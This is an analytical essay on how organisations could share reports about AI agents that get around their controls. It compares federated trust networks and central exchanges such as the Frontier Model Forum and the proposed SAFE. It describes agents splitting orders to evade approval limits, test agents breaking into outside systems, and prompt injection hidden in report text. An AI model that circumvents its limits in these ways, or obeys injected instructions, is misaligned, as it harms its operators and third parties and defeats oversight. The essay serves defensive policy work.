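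If someone compromises an issuing node, all its attestations enter a grace period and need manual review. According to the draft, the node could issue fraudulent attestations until somebody notices. The draft's success criteria include three independent nodes issuing attestations and one dispute resolved from start to finish. In the draft, AEGIS still has to set up the body that would settle disputes.

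### Poisoned and mistaken reports

Poisoning means publishing false reports to influence what the recipients do. A supplier might claim that agents using a competitor's ordering service routinely escape their spending limits, so that other members block the service. An attacker might recommend a change that appears to strengthen recipients' defences but weakens them. The AEGIS Initiative addresses abuse of the network by letting recipients ignore or discount messages from sources with low trust. This should work reasonably well against strangers and known offenders, but it does little against a publisher that builds trust with accurate reports about minor matters before sending a false one, or against an attacker who has stolen an honest publisher's key.

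Measuring historical accuracy also requires somebody to find out which reports were true. If the hospital applies its limit to the total of related orders and nothing bad happens, the manufacturer's warning may have prevented a loss or may have been unnecessary, so the hospital learns almost nothing about the manufacturer's accuracy. Other members' opinions could help, but RFC-0004 treats trust scores as local and bars nodes from publishing them as attestations, because the scores could circulate and influence security decisions elsewhere. It is therefore unclear where a publisher's "federation reputation" comes from, though the published outcomes of disputes about attestations are one possible source.

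Although GFN-1 treats messages as advice, other AEGIS documents attach automatic consequences to them. In the AEGIS Initiative's older trust model, a high-confidence alert from another member can immediately cut an actor's trust to zero. The node then refuses all the actor's pending requests and passes the revocation on to others. Under a similar rule in the attestation draft, an organisation with the highest level of attestation automatically loses it if a single publisher in class L1 or above sends a high-severity signal that names the organisation.

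A false signal of this kind would be slow to undo. Under the draft, most recipients should learn of a revocation within a minute, but a dispute can take 14 days, plus another 30 on appeal. Only members in class L1 or above can open a dispute. The organisation could apply for a new attestation, but its application would fail if any high-severity signal had named it during the review period or the seven days before it. Since the review period is normally at least 30 days, one false signal could keep an organisation without an attestation for more than five weeks. This check sets no minimum level of trust for the sender of the signal. It would be safer to suspend the attestation and have a second member confirm the evidence before revoking it.

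Honest publishers also make mistakes. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's July account of what Claude Mythos 5 believed needed the correction that followed in September. RFC-0004 lets a publisher revoke a policy, but its required fields for circumvention reports include no way to mark a report as corrected or withdrawn. A publisher can send a second report about the same technique, but recipients then have to work out that it replaces the first. Signatures at least make it hard for a publisher to deny having sent the original.

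### When a second report should count

A recipient that cannot verify a report can wait to see whether anyone else has observed the same problem. A second report is stronger confirmation if its publisher found the problem independently.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the manufacturer's report is genuine, meaning that it describes a real technique. A retailer then publishes a matching report. The hospital estimates that the retailer would do so with probability 0.5 if the technique were real, because many organisations would miss it, and with probability 0.05 if it were not. These numbers are only illustrative. Out of 100 such reports, 60 would be genuine and the retailer would match 30 of them. Of the 40 false ones, it would match two. So when a match appears, the report is genuine in 30 cases out of 32, and the probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.94:

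(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94

Now suppose the retailer merely copied the manufacturer's report. It would have copied a false report just as readily, so its message is no evidence of whether this one is true. The probability stays at 0.6, however many others repeat the report.

Real cases will often lie in between. If the retailer has a one-in-five chance of repeating whatever it receives, and otherwise reports only its own findings, the same calculation gives 0.79. The hospital would need to know that chance. But RFC-0004 requires a field for the evidence behind a claim only in the risk signal. Without that field in the circumvention report, two reports may look like independent discoveries when both derive from the same news article.

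Details that a publisher could not have copied are more convincing, such as the outside storage account that OpenAI and Hugging Face had each found before they shared their findings. To obtain such details, a federation could have a second publisher state what it observed, and when, before it reads the first publisher's full account.

### Many identities with one owner

An attacker can back up their own false report through a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities that support each other. Tannenbaum's planned requirements for joining the federation are a decentralised identifier or similar credential, a commitment to adopt AEGIS's articles and a descriptive file on the applicant's website. One person could meet these requirements many times over, and autonomous agents are also invited to join. However, new nodes do not automatically receive high trust. According to RFC-0004,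 they can gain their first trust through an approved list, membership of a consortium or endorsement by existing members.

Weighting opinions by trust is not enough to stop this attack. The AEGIS Initiative's older model takes a weighted average of other nodes' opinions of an actor. If one honest node with a trust of 0.9 rates an agent at 0.2, and ten fake nodes, each with a trust of 0.3, rate it at 1.0, the average is 0.82. This is because the fake nodes' combined weight is more than three times the honest node's. GFN-1 may combine opinions differently, but any scheme that adds up many small amounts of trust has to limit how much newcomers can contribute in total.

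*TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a stricter remedy. It fixes the trust of a few well-known "seed" identities at 1.0 and maps who has dealt with whom. An identity that no chain of dealings connects to a seed gets a trust of zero. This excludes fake identities that deal only with each other, even a thousand of them, but it also excludes an honest newcomer without connections. The rule does not stop a fraudster who first does some genuine business with a trusted member. Whoever chooses the seeds also gains the kind of central influence that a federation is supposed to avoid.

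A recipient can protect itself more simply by counting independent observations instead of publishers. Ten reports that trace back to one investigation should then count as one report, whether they came from ten honest organisations or one dishonest person.

### Silence

The retailer calculation also applies when no second report comes. If the retailer would have reported a real technique half the time, its silence lowers the probability that the technique is real from 0.6 to about 0.44. This holds only if the retailer could have noticed the technique. If it keeps no records of its agent's orders, it would be silent either way, and the probability should stay at 0.6.

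A recipient usually can't tell these two situations apart. Some of the organisations that agents broke into this summer had noticed nothing, and in May and June OpenAI's staff saw warning signs without understanding them. All of them would have looked safe under a rule that treated silence as evidence of safety. RFC-0004 leaves open whether to treat silence this way, both for members that have never published a circumvention report and for agents that have never triggered the threat detector.

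GFN-1's decay formula at least avoids rewarding silence, but it can penalise organisations that have little to report. If t is in days, a careful company that finds one real problem a year would have its trust fall from 0.9 to about 0.02 between reports. Its next report would then probably go into quarantine, even though it described a real problem. The company could avoid this by sending trivial reports every few weeks, if GFN-1 counts any message as activity. Peers would have to read this filler, and the signal-quality factor would penalise it only if someone rated it.

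Reports would be more useful if members said what they had looked for. Anthropic's statement that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents is far more informative than the number three alone, and a review of the same size that found nothing would also have been worth publishing. AEGIS's attestations partly do this by naming the period that the check covered. *The Federated Agent Intelligence Protocol (FAIP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) goes further and proposes pooling records from every session of an agent's work, including what the agent tried and what its operator's software permitted or refused. Recipients could then compare the alarms with the amount of ordinary activity. However, such records can reveal business plans and personal data, so sharing them would be riskier for members.

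GFN-1 could also let a company stay trusted without sending filler reports by treating freshness and accuracy separately. If a company has been silent for a year, its peers have reason to ask whether it still runs the same systems and holds the same key, but little reason to doubt the accuracy of its old reports.

### Attacks on the reporting system

The discussion so far has assumed that the publisher's records are reliable, even when it misuses them. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker may target the records themselves. A compromised agent could alter its own logs, and its owner would then sign and publish a false account in good faith. An attacker who knows what a reporting scheme records could also design an attack that leaves no trace in those fields. The more the members standardise their reports, the easier it is to learn what they do not record. This is a reason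 to let each organisation log more than it shares and vary what it monitors.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe attacks meant to obtain information. Someone could provoke an incident at an organisation that has to report it, in the hope that the report will disclose trade secrets. Publishing only totals reduces this risk, but a person with several identities could submit their own reports and compare them with the totals to learn about a competitor's incident. They also warn that extensive reports leave more room for hidden data.

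Members may use AI agents to write and read reports, which adds another weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such agents to disclose information or insert it into a report. A recipient's agent might, for example, treat text in a report's description as an instruction. The recipient should therefore not let that agent change policies or permissions, and should have it treat every report as untrusted text, even one from a trusted publisher.

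### Evidence from a simulated federation

An experiment by Nguyen and Husain (2026), reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, offers some evidence about which of these problems identity checks can solve. It simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with a team of five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. The agents send each other requests, for example for a student's record. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. The ATI system checks who sent a request, whether a federation member vouches for the sender, and whether the agent about to act is running its approved model, tools and instructions. It also restricts what that agent may do and keeps a signed log.

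Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack on agents running on five mostly small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They used five wordings of each attack and repeated each wording three times. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had failed. Without ATI, 43% of attempts failed, usually because the model itself refused. With all the checks on, 84% failed. Both figures include some values they inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the failure rate rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

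The checks worked best against false identities and altered agents. When the researchers secretly replaced an agent's model, the attack succeeded every time without ATI and failed every time with it. ATI made no real difference against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, where 51% of attempts failed without it and 52% with it. A poisoned report with a valid signature is this second kind of attack, because the danger is in its content.

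In another case, a partner organisation had been compromised and was sending out harmful material. Checking whether the partner was still trusted raised the share of failed attempts from 37% to 93%. But in the simulation, the recipient already knew about the compromise and had revoked its trust. In practice, somebody has to discover the compromise and tell the others, which is the purpose of a federation for sharing reports. Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute revocations or measure how long recovery would take.

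The experiment also did not test publisher trust, because its members exchanged requests rather than reports. No organisation had to decide whether a warning was true, weigh a publisher's record or recognise that two reports came from the same source. All eight organisations ran inside a single program with a shared log, and the attacks involved only two of them. Four of the five judging models were also models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

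RFC-0004 lists the work of verifying signatures among the design's drawbacks, but ATI's identity and certificate checks took about 151 microseconds per request on a laptop. At that speed, a node could check a thousand reports in under a fifth of a second, whereas a person reviewing the quarantine queue might need several minutes for each one.

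## Central exchanges

Analysts at a central exchange do the comparisons that each member of a federation does for itself. The manufacturer would send them its report on split orders, and they would decide whether hospitals and retailers needed a warning such as Advisory 14.

### Gains and losses against a federation

Members may tell an exchange more than they would tell each other. In a federation, the manufacturer's reports go to its peers, which may include competitors, so it would probably leave out the agent trace, which shows its suppliers and prices. It might still show the trace to an exchange's analysts if they had promised confidentiality. The analysts could then work out whether the manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent had split orders for the same reason, and pass on only the conclusion. They could also collect the retailer's evidence before the retailer had seen the manufacturer's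 report.

An exchange also saves members work. In a federation of 120 organisations that all publish reports, each has to decide how far to trust the other 119, which takes 14,280 judgements in total. In an exchange with 120 members, each member judges only the body that runs it, and that body judges each member, which takes 240.

A central exchange also makes reporting simpler. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how a person who finds a flaw in several developers' models has to report it to each developer separately, because their reporting channels do not connect. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a central organisation to sort such reports and coordinate between the parties. One precedent outside AI is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything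 from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each to the agency responsible. It is among the examples in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews reporting in nine safety-critical US industries.

A central body can also combine partial accounts of the same event. In a US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. An exchange might have matched what Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew in July, but it would have saved little time because OpenAI made the connection itself a day after its monitoring alert. If OpenAI had reported the warning signs of May and June, comparing them with other developers' records would have helped more.

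Putting everything in one place can make a breach more damaging. An attacker who breaks into an exchange may get the confidential evidence of every member, whereas breaking into one node of a federation exposes that member's records and whatever its peers have sent it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises treating the sharing system itself as a high-value asset, because a compromise could leave members worse off than if they had shared nothing. Mistakes also affect more members. If the exchange's analysts wrongly dismiss the manufacturer's report, nobody else hears of it, whereas in a federation the hospital could have read it and disagreed.

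Anonymity works less well in a small exchange. Suppose the analysts remove the sender's name from a report and circulate it to six members. Each reader can narrow the sender to five other companies, and a detail about the model may leave only one. Removing the name protects a member much better in an exchange of 120 companies that all use the same few models.

Members also have to trust whoever runs the exchange. Wei and Heim found that agencies without regulatory powers can win more trust from those who submit reports, because such agencies cannot punish them. Regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on their own work. An exchange that depends on fees from a few large developers could face a similar temptation when a warning concerns one of those developers' products.

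An organisation can use both designs. The manufacturer could immediately send its peers a short warning and give the exchange the full trace. The exchange could publish its advisories to a federation, where the hospital would weigh them like any other publisher's.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that AI developers support, runs an exchange that its members already use. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June, names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed the information-sharing agreement the Forum announced in March 2025.

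The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and a report might describe the attackers, their methods or the traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

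The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. The update does not give the number of reports, how long they took to reach other members or an example of a safeguard changed as a result. It is good evidence that members use the channel but weak evidence of how much it helps.

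The incidents in Irregular's tests would have been a good trial of the channel, since they involved models from four of the six members. Anthropic knew of its own cases by 24 July, and one message through the Forum could have alerted the other three that day, five days before OpenAI heard from Irregular. The members may have used the channel without saying so, since it is confidential. As of 10 September, the February update was still the latest news item on the Frontier Model Forum website.

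It is also unclear whether the agreement covers such a case. A test environment with an unintended internet connection is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. The nearest category is capabilities of concern, because the models showed what they could do on their own. But a report in that category might have left out that the contractor's environment was open to the internet, which the other members most needed to know.

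The Forum's membership also limits the channel. Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI all held evidence about the summer's incidents, but none of them is a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so an insurer or a hospital would have to wait.

The Forum also keeps its exchange separate from reports to governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides that covers the Forum's work, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange in many directions for learning, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after an event. The slides caution against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting duties, since members might then hesitate to share anything.

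### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident. It grew from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120 within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On 4 August it published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

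Under the draft, as Axios describes it, members would agree to report when an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, when it breaches confidential information, and when an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses, which could make up much of what an exchange receives. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm.

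The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so Anthropic's cases would count whatever its models believed about their targets. The manufacturer's case probably would not count, because its agent used only permitted systems. SAFE is mainly about agents that harm outsiders, so it covers only part of circumvention.

Members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software around a model, which has a view of everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison suits SAFE, which imitates the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. Unlike a flight recorder, however, an agent's records may contain working passwords. A member would have to cancel these before letting outside experts read the evidence, as Hugging Face cancelled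 the credentials the intruders had taken.

The table illustrates the draft's schedule with Anthropic's three incidents, which the company had found by 24 July, and counts every period as if it had started on that date. Anthropic is not a member of the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline, and Axios reported the others.

| Step in the draft | Deadline | Date in Anthropic's case | What Anthropic did |
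|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | From 24 July | Notified them on 27 July |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 27 July | Probably not applicable, as the data came from an outside organisation |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 30 July | Published its findings on 30 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 23 August | Had already published |
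| Give an update on remedies | 90 days | 22 October | Published a further account in September |

Anthropic came close to keeping the schedule without having agreed to it, but Google did not. Google had known about Gemini's intrusions since July, so its public report would have been due no later than 30 August, nearly three weeks before it confirmed them. But the draft might not have forced Google to publish earlier, because the 30-day report is due only "when appropriate" and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Google's argument that its model had done no harm might have justified the delay under that wording. The confidential report would have mattered more, because within days it could have warned other developers that used Irregular.

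Loose wording of this kind has weakened other reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies left breaches unreported even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Much also depends on when the four days begin. If they begin once a member has confirmed an incident, OpenAI would have had until 24 July, four business days after it found the Hugging Face credentials. If the alert of 27 June had instead counted as a near miss, a report would have been due on 2 July, six days before the agents reached the internet. But the staff who dealt with the alert saw no need to stop the tests, so they would not have filed that report under any deadline.

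The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes reviews that would cover the whole system: the model, its safeguards, its tools, the environment it runs in, monitoring, the people who operate it and outside suppliers. Anthropic's incidents show why a review should not stop at the model, since retraining the models would not have closed the contractor's internet connection or revealed the earliest incident sooner. SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. It could also publish tests, detection rules, reference configurations and machine-readable policies.

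The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". That would stop an agency from directing the exchange, but members might still worry about what it could learn there. Confidential reporting would be harder if an observer also regulated a member, unless the rules barred that observer from seeing identifiable reports.

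Nvidia gave up its leading position soon afterwards. By early September the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Techzine reports that Nvidia stepped back so that no single vendor would steer it. This makes the promise of neutrality more believable, but participation remains a problem because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined when the alliance published the draft. An exchange without them could still get information from victims, cloud providers and deployers. In July, for example, it would have had Hugging Face's log, but not the records that identified whose agents were responsible.

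SAFE is still a proposal. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described it as one on 3 September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, was still inviting comments on the draft. Nothing public since then indicates that the exchange has begun taking reports.

### US government channels

The US government had a channel for AI incidents before SAFE or the FMF agreement. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protects that information, and what CISA does after receiving it (CISA, 2025).

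It is unclear whether anyone still uses the playbook. Gekker and colleagues named the JCDC in July 2026 as an existing mechanism to build on, so the partnership seems to have survived. But the playbook depends on CISA having staff to act on what partners send, and in February Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency was trying to replace staff it had lost.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a more permanent body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC to cover a technology rather than an industry.

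In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, objected that the plan was aimed at the wrong members. The plan refers to sharing threat information across critical infrastructure sectors, which they take to mean power companies, hospitals and others that use AI, but not the companies that develop the most advanced models. They propose a centre for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the main cloud providers and the security agencies. The agencies would share what they know about attackers and warn of operations in progress. The companies would report incidents and new methods of attack, including attacks on the models themselves, such as data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the training data.

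Their objection fits the plan's wording better than it fits what officials have said since. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, discussed the centre at an industry summit on 3 February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive's account describes a centre for the AI industry that would probably help AI companies compare threats and brief the government. Officials may therefore already have intended to include developers, but they had not settled the design. Andersen said a draft memo with several options and no timeline was circulating among the agencies, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that talks with industry were continuing.

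Andersen also said the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to set up a parallel group. Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE.

The AI-ISAC evidently did not exist in July 2026, when Gekker and colleagues were still calling for one, and it has probably not opened since. That month, the White House announced a related group under a June executive order. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found, so that they do not all investigate the same ones. This could protect a hospital from an attacker who uses AI, but the hospital would not learn how its own purchasing agent might get past a limit.

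Experts disagree about whether a new body is necessary. Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, followed by a workshop. Participants ranked better sharing of information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues argue for a dedicated organisation because existing channels do not reliably get reports of AI incidents to everyone affected. They say the Frontier Model Forum provides some coordination but has gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day sharing. They add that speed matters more in AI than elsewhere, because a vulnerability may be irrelevant within months as models change.

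The lead author and two co-authors work for Irregular, the contractor in this summer's incidents. They disclose that some of the paper's recommendations could bring the company business, though their examples don't include information sharing.

Meserole takes the opposite view, that building on existing relationships will be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He asks for clearer guidance on what companies may lawfully share, and for channels that prioritise a few important signals over a large volume of reports. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has a stake in the question. His argument is strongest for developers, who already have the Forum and their own voluntary arrangements with the government. It is weaker for victims, contractors and ordinary deployers, because admitting them would turn a small group of competitors into a different kind of organisation.

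### How the designs compare

Wei and Heim set out seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether the law compels reporting, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives. The table adapts these to the four schemes and adds deadlines, legal protection, and status.

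| | FMF agreement | SAFE draft | AI-ISAC in the Action Plan | JCDC AI playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning among developers | Learning, with some public disclosure | Warning infrastructure sectors of AI-related threats | Awareness of cybersecurity risks to AI |
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Open to developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, researchers and infrastructure operators; governments observe | Undecided | US agencies, companies and international partners |
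| Reportable events | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing of live targets and some near misses | AI security threats | Cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Members agree to report | Undecided | Voluntary |
| Deadlines | None published | From immediate notice to 90 days | None yet | None binding |
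| Confidentiality | Confidential exchange among members | Confidential first report, then a public one when appropriate | Undecided | Playbook describes the protections |
| Output | Jailbreak collections, guidance and test datasets | Recommended controls, tests and detection rules | Probably alerts to companies and infrastructure operators | Follow-up by CISA |
| Legal protection | Procedures to comply with antitrust law | No safe harbour | Undecided | Playbook describes existing protections but creates none |
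| Status | In use | Draft, open for comment in September 2026 | Not set up as of July 2026 | Published January 2025; current use unclear |

An exchange's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability, which means making somebody answer for harm, and find that few systems achieve both. People report their mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but accountability requires names and consequences. The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as a scheme for learning rather than blame, yet members would also have to publish accounts of many incidents within 30 days. A company that expects to publish may leave the most useful admissions out of its confidential report. SAFE could reduce this problem by requiring only the facts of the event in the public report and keeping the analysis of causes confidential.

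The schemes also use "security" for different things. Wei and Heim define safety as protecting people from an AI system, and security as protecting the system from people. By those definitions, the Forum's first two categories concern security, while most of what SAFE calls security incidents are safety incidents. The two exchanges would therefore overlap less than their descriptions suggest. If an outsider manipulated an agent into attacking a third party, Amazon and Microsoft, which take part in both groups, might have to send the case to each, but a common format would let them write the report once.

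None of the four schemes would clearly have accepted the manufacturer's report. The manufacturer does not develop AI models, its agent did not break into anything, and nobody attacked it. An exchange that issued warnings like Advisory 14 would need a broader scope than any of these schemes. To handle the extra reports, it could ask for only a short structured record of each minor case and use software to count and group the records. Its analysts could then review only cases of unauthorised access and groups of minor cases that are growing.

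## How much detail a report should give

A short structured record is enough for counting cases, but an organisation that has to stop a technique usually needs to know how it works. Those details could also help somebody copy the technique, and the risk of a leak grows with each member that receives them.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare defences before the public knows. In July 2025, hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint servers, and several experts suspected a leak from the programme, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated and limited access for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to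 the government, including China. Windows Central reports that Chinese members now get "a more general written description" instead of code that demonstrates a flaw, and only when the patch comes out. Microsoft made these changes while the leak was still only a suspicion.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with membership. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, independently of the others. With six members, as in the Frontier Model Forum, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With 120, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance, it is about 70%. The 1% is only illustrative, but a large exchange should expect some of what it sends to every member to leak.

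### Whether attackers already know

Supporters of full disclosure doubt that secrecy lasts. *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, argues that whoever finds a flaw should tell the vendor and the public. The vendor can then write a patch, others can help with solutions, and each user can judge how urgently to act.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, contrasts this view with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" and argues that each is right under different conditions. Secrecy works best against a first attack and works badly when attackers can easily probe the same defence and learn from each attempt, as they can with mass-market software. An insurer's claims agent is similarly exposed because customers can keep trying new arguments on it. An agent that only the purchasing department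 uses is harder for outsiders to probe, though the agent itself may try one way after another around its controls.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this counterfactual possession. If attackers would soon discover a technique themselves or hear of it from each other, publishing it does little extra harm. The attackers who gain most from publication are able to apply a technique but not to discover it, so publication can do harm even if the most expert attackers may already know the technique. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

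Even a technique that is new to attackers may be worth publishing if defenders can respond quickly. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems for buildings in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace those systems. Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits useful social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They were writing about research that helps people misuse AI, so their conclusion applies only partly to agents that escape their limits. For example, a company can change the software that checks orders, but it also has to find managers to review the extra purchases.

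*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, especially when many other flaws were coming out, but the total volume of attacks was the same. Limited disclosure therefore seems to have delayed attacks rather than preventing them, which is valuable only if defenders use the extra time.

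Keeping the details of split orders secret would achieve almost nothing, because official guidance on purchase cards already describes the practice and agents have found it without help. It would also leave companies that check each order separately without a warning. The case for restricting details would be much stronger if one laboratory's agent had found a new way past a widely used safeguard that nobody could yet repair.

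### Grades of detail

An exchange can send different recipients different amounts of detail. Gekker and colleagues recommend tiers of access with enforceable rules on handling and use. Everyone could receive the category of a technique and its mitigation, vetted members could also receive rules for detecting it, and only the exchange's analysts and the affected party would see the full evidence.

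Detection rules need protection because an attacker can use them to find out what will escape notice. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also detect it. When its developers removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the developers also trained the detector on many of them. SAFE would have to decide which of its detection rules and tests are safe for attackers to read.

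Security teams already mark how far recipients may share information, using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The table defines each label according to FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* and shows how the manufacturer might use it.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Purchasing-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Agents may divide orders to avoid approval limits; apply the limit to the total |
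| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | The models involved and how often members have seen the behaviour |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | The exact period and amounts that trigger an alert |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only | The agent trace, for the exchange's analysts |
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | A warning to one analyst on 18 March that the manufacturer has not yet closed the gap |

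The labels can keep a report from people who need it. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) allows the people who run an exchange to pass the manufacturer's AMBER report to members, but does not allow ordinary members to do so. Under AMBER+STRICT, even those who run the exchange need the manufacturer's permission. AMBER also lets recipients share information with their clients but not with their suppliers. A hospital that received the detection rule could therefore not show it to the company that supplies its purchasing agent, although that company might be the only one able to change the agent. The manufacturer can prevent this by adding a note that allows recipients to inform such suppliers. It should also define the community for a GREEN report, because the default is cybersecurity specialists, and purchasing managers need the warning too.

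CISA says the labels are not legally binding, so an exchange needs a membership agreement to enforce them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. A May 2026 issue brief from the Forum lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, evaluations and incident response, all restricted to safety and security. These limits give a member some protection against competitors using its report to improve their products, but they offer no protection once the report has leaked.

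FIRST leaves the use of sharing labels in automated exchanges to the designers of those exchanges. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Governance Event Model* (2026), also known as RFC-0004, has no field for a sharing label in its common wrapper. A minor update could add one, but the specification requires software to ignore any field it does not recognise, so a node that had not yet updated could treat a restricted report as unrestricted. The specification also allows members to distribute messages through replicated append-only logs. Every node keeps a copy of these logs and nobody can delete an entry, so a publisher that included too much detail could not withdraw it.

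### Embargoes

An embargo is a period during which recipients keep a report private, usually until a fix exists. Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the vendor before telling the public. OpenAI borrowed this idea in 2019 when it delayed the release of its full GPT-2 text generator over fears of misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate the model, objected that software embargoes often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several. A software embargo can also end when a patch is ready, but no patch could stop convincing fake text from fooling people.

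Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that language models have made it easy to work backwards from a public patch to the weakness it repairs. It suggests that projects may have to consider whether it is safe to publish a patch before most users can install it. This is one company's opinion, but the same reasoning applies to mitigations. Anyone who reads that a limit should cover the total of related orders can guess how agents got around it. When a mitigation reveals the technique, there is little point in withholding the description, so the organisation has to decide whether to issue the warning at all.

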